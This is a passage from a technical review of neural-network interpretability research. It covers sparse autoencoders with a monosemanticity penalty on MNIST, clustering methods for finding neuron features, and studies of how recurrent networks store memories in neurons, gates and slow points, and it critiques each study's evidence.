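MSE is the average squared error of the reconstruction, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $w_j$ is its vector of incoming weights. The middle term favours having few active units. The last term, the monosemanticity term, sums over the units active on the current image. It compares the current image's embedding for unit $j$ with the embedding of $\bar h_j$, a running average of the inputs that previously activated the unit. At each update the average keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new input. The term penalises a unit that responds to angles on one image and to loops on the next.

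The experiment used an MNIST network with one fully connected hidden layer of 64 neurons and 94.0% accuracy. The autoencoder had 512 units and trained for one pass through the training set, with the new term taking effect about 40% of the way through.

| Measurement | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy lost when reconstructions replace the activations | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |
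| Units active on an image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Average distance between a typical unit's embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Images that activate a typical unit | 7 | 32 |
| Units that never activate | 23.8% | 3.7% |

The term made each unit's embeddings much more alike and made most of the dead units active. But the reconstructions became worse, accuracy fell three times as much, and nearly four times as many units were active on each image. Foote suggests that each unit came to represent a single but broader feature. One unit responded to lines or curves across the middle of the image and raised the scores for 9, 6 and 4, and to a lesser extent for 7 and 8.

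Foote offers only a tentative impression that the units became easier to understand. The fall in distance is not independent evidence of this, because the loss directly rewarded it. A unit could also score perfectly without having a single meaning. If all its weight were on one hidden neuron, every embedding would have one non-zero entry and point in the same direction, so the distance would be zero even if that neuron were polysemantic. Deleting units and measuring how much worse the network classifies each digit would be a better test. Foote describes the work as early research on a small model.

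### Clustering images by a whole layer's activity

Each of Foote's autoencoder units corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, which can mix many neurons. Clustering can also find such directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) described each image by the average activation of each of the 256 channels in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They clustered the images with k-means and treated each cluster centre as a direction. A direction's activation on an image is the sum of the channels' activations, weighted by the centre's values.

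An image-comparison program scored each channel and each direction by how similar its five top images were. The directions scored higher than the channels, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them. Their advantage was largest for similarity of colour and smaller for similarity of class. The program's scores agreed moderately well with people's judgements in earlier experiments on early layers.

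An untrained network showed a similar gap, so the result is weak evidence that training stored features in superposition. K-means groups images that produce similar activations, and even random filters respond similarly to two mostly blue images, so the top images for a cluster centre will tend to look alike in any network. Unlike the other methods here, this one studies cluster centres instead of single neurons.

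### Clustering, labelling and checking

SIEVE, a method that Ji and colleagues published in March 2026, combines clustering with the check on generated pictures that showed "curly dense coat" was a good label for a ResNet-18 neuron.

1. Keep a neuron only if its activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times its median, so that it clearly prefers some images.
2. Take its 20 strongest images and crop each to the region that activates it most.
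3. Turn each crop into a list of features and cluster the lists, choosing the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own cluster and far from the others.
4. For each cluster, choose the two phrases that CLIP rates as most similar to the crops on average.
5. Generate pictures from each phrase and compute the activation rate, the share of them that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do.
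6. Discard phrases whose rate is below the average, and compute the average again over the rest.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the final average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Ji and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.3% |
| Without clustering | 81.5% |
| Without selecting neurons | 77.9% |
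| Without checking | 72.9% |
| None of the three | 45.6% |

Clustering adds about five points, the smallest gain of the three parts. Checking adds more, partly because throwing away the worst half of any set of scores raises its average. Dropping the ResNet-18 neuron's worse phrase raises its average from 62% to 98%, but leaves whatever the images in that cluster had in common without a description. The comparison with CLIP-Dissect also favours SIEVE, because CLIP-Dissect had to label every neuron and keep every label. On the output neurons, where the right answer is known, the two methods did about equally well.

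The silhouette score is also defined only for two or more clusters, so a method that uses it to choose the number of clusters will split the images even for a neuron with a single meaning, unless it has a separate rule for that case. This does little harm if both clusters get the same name, but it means the number of clusters can't be used as a count of meanings.

SIEVE was tested on large networks trained on ImageNet and Places365, and on one ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. The activation rate was 75.5% on the satellite network, compared with 84.4% on Places365, because the generated pictures looked unlike real aerial views. Generated pictures of pen strokes might likewise look unlike real MNIST digits. A program that draws strokes at chosen angles and positions would probably produce better test images than a generator trained on photographs.

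### Grouping neurons by the images they share

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses clusters of images to group neurons, which allows a neuron to belong to more than one group. To explain how a network recognises a class, it starts at the output neuron for that class and works backwards.

1. Cut the images of the class into patches of several sizes, and find the 50 patches that activate the neuron most.
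2. Find the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to the neuron's response to those patches, usually 16 of them. These are its core neurons.
3. For each core neuron, find its own 50 top patches and cluster them by the activity they produce in the network.
4. Cluster the resulting patch clusters from all the core neurons together. Neurons whose patch clusters fall into the same larger cluster form a group.
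5. Ask a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, to name what each group's patches have in common.

Suppose core neuron P has one cluster of patches showing petals and another showing wings, Q has only a petal cluster, and R has a wing cluster and a leaf cluster. The groups are then P and Q for petals, P and R for wings, and R alone for leaves. Clustering the neurons by activity or by connections would have put P in only one group.

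Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), both trained on ImageNet. Switching off the core neurons lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of random neurons. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while random deletions had hardly any effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. These results are good evidence that NeurFlow finds important neurons, but they don't test its groups, which would require comparing them with other groups of core neurons.

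In a study of the class "bee", NeurFlow found groups of neurons in a late layer of ResNet50 for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Images that the network wrongly classified as bees mostly scored high on the groups for petals and backgrounds. Switching off those groups changed the network's answers, while switching off random neurons had a negligible effect. The bee score fell most for images that showed the feature whose group was switched off. A CIFAR-10 network might similarly use blue sky or green grass to recognise airplanes or horses, and the same procedure could look for such shortcuts.

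Even this experiment cannot isolate one meaning of a polysemantic neuron. Switching off P to remove its response to petals also removes its response to wings, so any damage reflects the loss of both. In a small network, it would be easy to switch P off on the images in one cluster at a time and measure the change in accuracy for each.

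## Recurrent networks that read or remember images

Sorting the images that activate a neuron can separate its meanings. In a recurrent network, a neuron's meaning can also change over time, because the neuron produces a new output at every step.

### Roles that change from step to step

A hypothetical network with two ReLU neurons, A and B, has to remember whether an image showed a 4. A outputs 1 when a 4 appears, and both neurons stay at 0 for any other digit. From then on, each neuron copies the other's previous output.

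| Steps since the image | A after a 4 | B after a 4 | Both after any other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At even steps, A separates 4s from other digits perfectly and B carries no information. At odd steps, B separates them perfectly and A carries no information, so "A is for 4s" is true only half of the time. Setting A to zero during step 1 changes nothing, but doing so during step 2 erases the memory. The usual ablation, which holds a neuron at zero throughout, would show that the network needs A but not when.

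The weights are also harder to read. A first-layer neuron in a fully connected network has a 28-by-28 weight image, but a recurrent neuron that reads MNIST row by row has only 28 pixel weights, which form a strip one pixel high. The same strip applies to every row, so it shows where ink within a row raises the output. It doesn't show which rows matter, because that depends on the hidden state.

Zou, Li and Huang (2021), in *Ensemble perspective for understanding temporal credit assignment*, looked at how selectivity develops over time in a network of 100 ReLU neurons that read MNIST digits one pixel at a time. They measured it with

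$$\text{SLI} = \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{N}}\left[1-\frac{\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_s r_s\big)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_s r_s^2}\right]$$

where $r_s$ is the neuron's response to digit $s$ at a given step and $N$ is 10. Like class selectivity, the index runs from 0 for equal responses to 1 for a response to a single digit. Most neurons responded strongly to a few digits, some responded to a single digit, and the rest stayed silent. Selectivity appeared only shortly before the network gave its answer, after hundreds of pixels. A gallery of the digits that most activate a neuron at the last step would therefore reveal little about what it did while the network was reading the image. Zou and colleagues show one example neuron of each type, which makes the proportions hard to judge.

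The training method also estimates, for each connection, how likely it is to be absent and how much its weight can vary. About 1% of the recurrent connections ended up always present with a fixed weight. Removing these could reduce accuracy to chance, while removing the same number of random connections had little effect. The network depended on these few connections even though most of its neurons were not clearly tied to a single digit.

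### Gates

A plain recurrent neuron computes its output afresh at every step, which makes it hard for a network to hold on to anything for long. Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, address this by giving each neuron a private store called the cell state. (Researchers often call the whole neuron a cell.) For a single cell,

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

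Here $c_t$ is the cell state, $h_t$ is the output, and $\tilde c_t$ is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The other three quantities are gates between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the cell keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state other neurons receive. With $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$ the cell keeps its value, and with $f_t = 0$ and $i_t = 1$ the candidate replaces it.

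Small differences in a forget gate's value compound over many steps. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 keeps 82% of a value after 20 steps but only 0.04% after 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. At 0.999, it keeps 46% after 784 steps.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design without a separate cell state:

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\,\tilde h_t$$

The update gate $z_t$ serves as both the forget gate and the input gate, so a GRU neuron can take in new information only to the extent that it discards old information. The reset gate sets how much the previous hidden state influences the candidate $\tilde h_t$.

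Each gate has its own weights on the current input and on the previous outputs of every cell in the layer. In a layer of 128 LSTM cells that reads one pixel at a time, each cell has 520 weights and biases, which together don't form a picture. A cell can also hold information while its output gate is closed. Its output is then zero, so it would seem idle to someone who recorded only outputs.

### Testing one cell at a time

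In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) studied single LSTM cells the way engineers often study an unfamiliar device, by feeding in simple signals and recording the output. They took each cell out of a trained network, keeping only its weights on the input and on its own previous output. They fed it a sine wave and a step signal, which is 0 for the first half of the time and 1 for the second half, and took five measurements of its output.

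| Measurement | Signal | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | step | How far the output moves, and in which direction |
| Settling time | step | How long the output takes to come within 10% of its final value |
| Amplitude | sine | How widely the output swings |
| Frequency | sine | How fast the output swings |
| Correlation | sine | Whether the output rises or falls when the input rises |

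The cell-by-cell analysis used a 64-cell network that read MNIST digits one pixel at a time. In response to a step input, about half of the cells raised their output and half lowered it. Ranked by settling time, about 20 cells were fast and about 10 were slow. This ranking agreed with how the cells behaved in the complete network. When the network read a 6, the fast cells reacted to pixel changes almost at once and the slow cells a little later.

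They ran the deletion tests on four 128-cell networks, one trained on sequential MNIST and three on non-image data (stock prices, carbon dioxide levels and protein sequences). On MNIST, accuracy fell most when they deleted cells with a large output change in either direction or a large amplitude. The measurements also predicted that the protein network's cells would be about equally important, and the deletion tests confirmed this. However, Hasani and colleagues highlight the trend with a moving average over 23 cells, so the ranking may predict the effect of deleting a single cell much less well than the smooth curves suggest.

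Taking a cell out of its network removes its connections to the other cells, and its memory can depend on them. Neuron A in the example above has no connection to itself, so on its own it would lose an input after one step, although A and B together retain it indefinitely.

Settling time does not measure memory either. Suppose two cells have fully open output gates, and the step signal adds 0.5 to each cell's state at every step. One cell has a forget gate of 1 and the other has a forget gate of 0.5.

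| Steps after the input rises | Output with forget gate 1 | Output with forget gate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| eventually | 1 | 0.76 |

Both cells come within 10% of their final output at the third step, so they have the same settling time. If they then receive no new input, the first keeps its cell state indefinitely, while the second loses half of its at every step.

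The measurements describe how fast and how strongly a cell reacts, but not what in a digit it reacts to. They require no images, which makes them an easy way to choose which cells to study. Hasani and colleagues also used them to compare networks of 32 to 320 cells. The amplitude fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cells, which they interpret as each cell contributing less to the answer in a larger network.

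### Holding a class in the whole hidden state

Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019), in *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the hidden state as a whole. Their networks had to recognise one image and hold its class through a delay. Each trial lasted 20 steps. The input was an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image at one step and random noise at all the others. At least five steps after the image, a separate input signalled the network to output the class. At all other steps, it had to output "null".

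The MNIST networks fed images directly into a single layer of 200 GRU or LSTM neurons. The CIFAR-10 network had 400 recurrent neurons after three convolutional and two fully connected layers, which extracted features from the images first. Its results therefore show more about how recurrent neurons retain a photograph's class than about how they recognise it.

Training on the full task failed because the networks learned to always answer "null". Haviv and colleagues avoided this with two training schedules. One began with two classes and gradually added the rest, while the other began with short delays and gradually lengthened them. Both led to similar accuracy on new images, 94% to 97% on MNIST and 70% to 72% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers made the delay longer than any in training, accuracy fell in all the networks but stayed above chance, and the networks trained with gradually longer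 delays always stayed more accurate.

To explain this, they treated the hidden state as a single point in a space with one dimension for each recurrent neuron (and, for LSTMs, one more for each cell state). At every step the network moves the point. If $F(\xi)$ is the state that follows state $\xi$ while the input stays constant, the speed at $\xi$ is

$$S(\xi) = \|F(\xi)-\xi\|$$

Haviv and colleagues found slow points, which are states where a network changes more slowly than at any nearby state. A network that reaches one barely changes, so it keeps whatever the state encodes.

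1. Average the hidden states that images of one class produce 15 steps after the image.
2. Fix the input at the average noise image.
3. Compute how the speed would change if each number in the hidden state changed slightly, and adjust the state to lower the speed. The weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat until the speed stops falling.

The search for slow points is similar to activation maximisation, but it adjusts a hidden state instead of an image and minimises speed instead of maximising a neuron's output. It found a slow point for every class, and at each point the network's answer was the corresponding class.

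The slower a class's slow point was, the more accurately the network still named that class after 1,000 steps on MNIST or 500 on CIFAR-10. This held for GRU and LSTM neurons and for both training schedules, in ten networks per setting on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. A state that drifts by 0.001 per step moves at most 0.02 in 20 steps, but can move by 1 over 1,000 steps, perhaps far enough to change the network's answer.

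An intervention provides stronger evidence. After the normal 140,000 training steps, the researchers trained the networks for another 5,000 with a penalty on speed:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\sum_{c} S(\bar\xi_c)$$

where $\bar\xi_c$ is either the slow point for class $c$ or simply the average hidden state for that class. Accuracy at very long delays improved dramatically compared with the same extra training without the penalty, and accuracy at the original delays hardly changed.

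Slow points also explain why adding classes one by one led to weaker memories. A new class took over part of the region around an existing slow point. In one MNIST network, the slow point for 8s branched off from the one for 5s, and accuracy then fell more on 5s than on the other digits. This pattern recurred in several networks. It would be hard to find by inspecting neurons one at a time, because the change was in how the layer behaved near one state.

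The two-neuron example shows how the whole state can explain a memory that no single neuron explains. If a 4 sets both A and B to 1, each neuron copies the other, so the state stays at (1, 1) and its speed is zero. Neither neuron has a connection to itself, so A alone cannot explain why its output lasts. Haviv and colleagues did not compare slow points with single-neuron measures, so a few neurons in these networks could still store most of the memory. A slow point, which for the MNIST GRU network is a list of 200 activations, also does not show what each neuron does.

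A network can also remember without slow points. In the original version of the example, where the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the speed is always 1.41 and the memory is perfect. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that networks trained on a simple delayed-response task can learn either slow regions or limit cycles, closed loops that the state keeps travelling around. The outcome depended on the task and the learning rate.

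Recurrent networks trained on text can also be much easier to describe as a whole than neuron by neuron. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several kinds of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Plotted over time, the activations of individual LSTM neurons looked inscrutable. But two or three directions in the hidden state accounted for about 90% of its variation, and the states at which the network would nearly stop changing lay along a single curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The networks are therefore well described as keeping a running total of the evidence.

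### Information that moves between neurons

*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) follows memories that can pass from neuron to neuron by measuring which neurons hold them at every step. It uses relay information, the measure that Hintze and Adami had used to find the neurons carrying each digit in a fully connected MNIST network. Both tasks are synthetic, although the abstract mentions real-world data, and neither uses MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the memory task, the network receives three yes-or-no values from three sensors and reports them later. In the block task, it watches a simulated block move past and then reports the block's size, direction and brightness.

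Each network had 12 recurrent neurons, which were plain tanh neurons, GRUs or LSTMs. After the last piece of information, the network received blank input for a delay of one to five steps before answering. Some networks were trained with a fixed delay and others with a random one. The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of task, delay and type of neuron, replacing any that failed to reach 98% accuracy.

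For each step after the information had arrived, they computed how much each neuron relayed about each of the three facts, using the same greedy removal of neurons as before. To test the result, they set the neurons that relayed one fact to zero. This reduced accuracy on that fact the most, but it usually reduced accuracy on the other two as well, because many neurons carried more than one fact. Hintze and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs −1, −0.2, 0.2 or 1. Its sign could represent the block's brightness, and its distance from zero the block's size. Reducing this neuron's outputs to two values, as Hintze and Adami did in their MNIST network, would preserve the information about brightness but lose the information about size.

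In one version of the memory task, the three values arrived at steps 4, 7 and 10 of 15. In GRU and LSTM networks, each value settled within about three steps and then stayed in the same neurons. In plain networks, each value kept moving from one group of neurons to another, so anyone who labelled the neurons at step 11 would have to relabel them at step 12.

The movement depended on training as well as on the type of neuron. Plain networks that had learned to answer after a random delay kept information in place much as the gated ones did. The two-neuron example suggests why. The same weights turn the hidden state into an answer at every step. If the answer is always due after two steps, the information only has to be in A at that moment. If it may be due after any number of steps, the information has to be in the same place each time.

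Hintze and colleagues suggest that this drift is part of why plain networks struggle with long sequences. That may be right, but information can move without being lost, as it does between A and B, and every network they analysed solved its task at the delays it had trained on. They acknowledge that they tested only two simple tasks.

*Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) shows activity moving between neurons in a network called the Wave-RNN as it reads MNIST digits one pixel at a time. The activity travels along the row of neurons in waves, so a pattern in one neuron reappears in its neighbour a little later. In a simpler recurrent network on the same task, bumps of activity stayed in the same neurons for a while and then faded. A neuron label that ignored time would make some sense in the simpler network but almost none in the Wave-RNN.

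The relay measure would be harder to apply to a network that reads MNIST row by row than to the synthetic tasks, because Hintze and colleagues compute it only after the network has received all the information. The last few rows of an MNIST image are usually blank, which leaves a short period after the digit ends. Adding blank rows, and training the network with a varying number of them, would lengthen this period.

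### When one or two neurons are enough

Some recurrent networks contain single neurons with a clear function. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied a network with two layers of 650 LSTM cells, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. To continue "the boy near the cars" with "greets" and not "greet", the network has to remember that the subject is singular while it reads a plural noun.

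The researchers fixed each of the 1,300 cells at zero in turn and counted how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Only zeroing cell 776 or cell 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the difficult sentences.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without cell 776 | Without cell 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 87.2% | less than 10% lower | 54.2% |
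| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 92.0% | 48.0% | less than 10% lower |
| No words between subject and verb | 100% | less than 10% lower | less than 10% lower |

The gates' behavior is consistent with these cells storing whether the subject is singular or plural. In the singular cell, the input gate opens when a singular subject appears and then closes, so later nouns cannot overwrite the value. The forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. The plural cell does the same for plural subjects. The two cells' outgoing weights also separate singular from plural verb forms, while those of two other cells that the researchers picked for comparison do not.

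Another cell, number 1150, appears to control the gates of the number cells. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops. Its weights to both number cells are exceptionally strong, positive to the forget gates and negative to the input gates, so the number cells keep their stored information while it is active. Removing the number cells from the network to test them in isolation, as Hasani and colleagues did with the cells they studied, would cut these connections.

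The single-cell explanation covers only part of how the network handles grammatical number. When the verb follows the subject closely, no single deletion matters much, because other cells also encode number. Ten of these just track the most recent noun, and deleting all ten harmed performance on these easy sentences significantly more than deleting random groups of ten did. The effect of a deletion also depends on the test sentences. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, removing the plural cell lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular cell had no comparable effect, so Lakretz and colleagues needed purpose-built sentences to find out what the singular cell does.

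Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to imitate a random process that switches between hidden states. In a network with 150 neurons, two groups of three "kick neurons" started the switches, one group for each direction. Silencing a group trapped the network in its current state, and doubling its activity made the network overshoot the next state. Interfering with neurons outside the circuit left the switching intact. The six kick neurons are only part of the explanation, because about 70 others accumulate the random input that sets them off.

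In both cases the neurons handle a choice between only two options, which may be why so few are enough. The networks of Haviv and colleagues had a similar problem, since they had to hold one of ten classes through a stretch of distracting noise. Deleting their neurons one at a time during the delay and measuring the damage to each class would show whether any work like the number cells.

### Clusters of states and clusters of neurons

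In much of the research on recurrent networks, clustering groups moments rather than neurons. If we record a network's activity in a table with one row for each moment and one column for each neuron, clustering the columns groups neurons that behave alike, while clustering the rows groups moments when the whole network was in a similar state. The ten regions that Haviv and colleagues saw in the hidden states of their MNIST networks, one for each digit, are groups of moments. A group like this can have a clear meaning, such as "the image was a 4", even if no neuron does.

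Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested whether groups of hidden states correspond to meanings. To know the correct meanings, they trained networks on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of a's needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Running the machine alongside the network gives the true state at every step.

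They scored each cluster $k$ by its ambiguity:

$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_q \frac{n_{q,k}}{n_k}\log_{|Q|}\frac{n_{q,k}}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of hidden states in the cluster, $n_{q,k}$ is the number of those that occurred while the machine was in state $q$, and $|Q|$ is the number of machine states. The score is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one machine state and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. With two machine states, a cluster split 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

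They analysed 1,350 networks trained on 59 languages.

| Method | Networks in which every group matched a single machine state |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on the true states | 91% |
| K-means, with eight clusters for each machine state | 58% |
| Mean-shift, with its smallest radius | 99% |

The first row shows that the information is nearly always there and easy to separate. K-means scored lower because it had to find the groups without labels. It also did poorly when given only as many clusters as there were machine states, which suggests that networks often use several separate regions for the same meaning. The mean-shift result is less impressive than it looks because the method sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 hidden states, and a cluster with one or two members can hardly be ambiguous.

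The type of neuron also mattered, with GRU networks producing the cleanest clusters and plain ReLU networks the least clean. For k-means with eight clusters per machine state, ambiguity averaged only 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst network. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clusters mostly match the true states if the method suits the network, but that safety-critical applications should not rely on them alone.

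*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) obtained a similar result with a small network that predicted the next letter in artificial sequences. The network's hidden states followed a recurring pattern whenever the sequence contained the chunk ABCD.

The method is harder to check on images. A network that reads a digit row by row may pass through states such as "a closed loop so far" or "one vertical stroke so far", but nobody has a list of the correct states. Comparing clusters with the ten digit classes tests only the states near the end. A researcher could instead mark the rows where each loop and stroke begins and check whether the clusters change there.

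### Single neurons in recurrent image networks

Few studies examine single neurons in recurrent networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the neuron-level work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses other data. For example, *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) compares each hidden neuron's average activation at each step between brain recordings that contain a particular response and recordings that don't. For an MNIST network that reads images row by row, a simple start would be to make the same comparison between 4s and 9s. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) does use MNIST, but it studies groups of neurons. It gives one digit to each of two connected recurrent sub-networks and measures how far each specialises in its own digit.

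The most detailed neuron-level study on both datasets comes from neuroscience. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed networks ten images in a fixed order of classes, such as 7, 8, 9, 0, 1 and so on, with a different handwritten example each time. There was one recurrent ReLU neuron for each pixel value, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Before the ReLU, each neuron's value was

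$$a_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the brightness of its pixel and $W h_{t-1}$ is the input from the other neurons. The networks did not learn to classify. Training only pushed the values of $a_t$ towards zero, as a stand-in for saving energy. The best way to do that is for the other neurons to cancel each pixel, which requires predicting the next image.

Ali and colleagues then looked for prediction neurons and error neurons. They defined a prediction neuron as one whose typical value on the last image of a sequence differed reliably from zero for at least one class, since training should have removed any value that served no purpose. They defined an error neuron as one that responded differently when a digit appeared out of order. The MNIST networks averaged about 17 prediction neurons and 552 error neurons. The prediction neurons sat mostly near the edges of the image, where pixels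 are nearly always black and a neuron's own pixel rarely disturbs it.

When the prediction neurons were switched off, the networks still saved some energy after the first image, but they no longer improved as the sequence went on, and their predictions stayed close to a blurred average digit. Switching off the same number of other neurons made little difference. The CIFAR-10 networks gave the same result with an average of only 1.8 prediction neurons out of 3,072. These results are evidence that a handful of recurrent neurons keep track of what the network has seen.

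The evidence for the error neurons is weaker. They make up 70% of the MNIST network, and a neuron qualifies if its response shows any statistically reliable difference, however small. Their number also varied widely between CIFAR-10 networks, with an average of 179 and a spread of 138. It is unclear whether a classifier would contain either kind of neuron, since these networks learned to cancel a predictable input and were never required to classify images.
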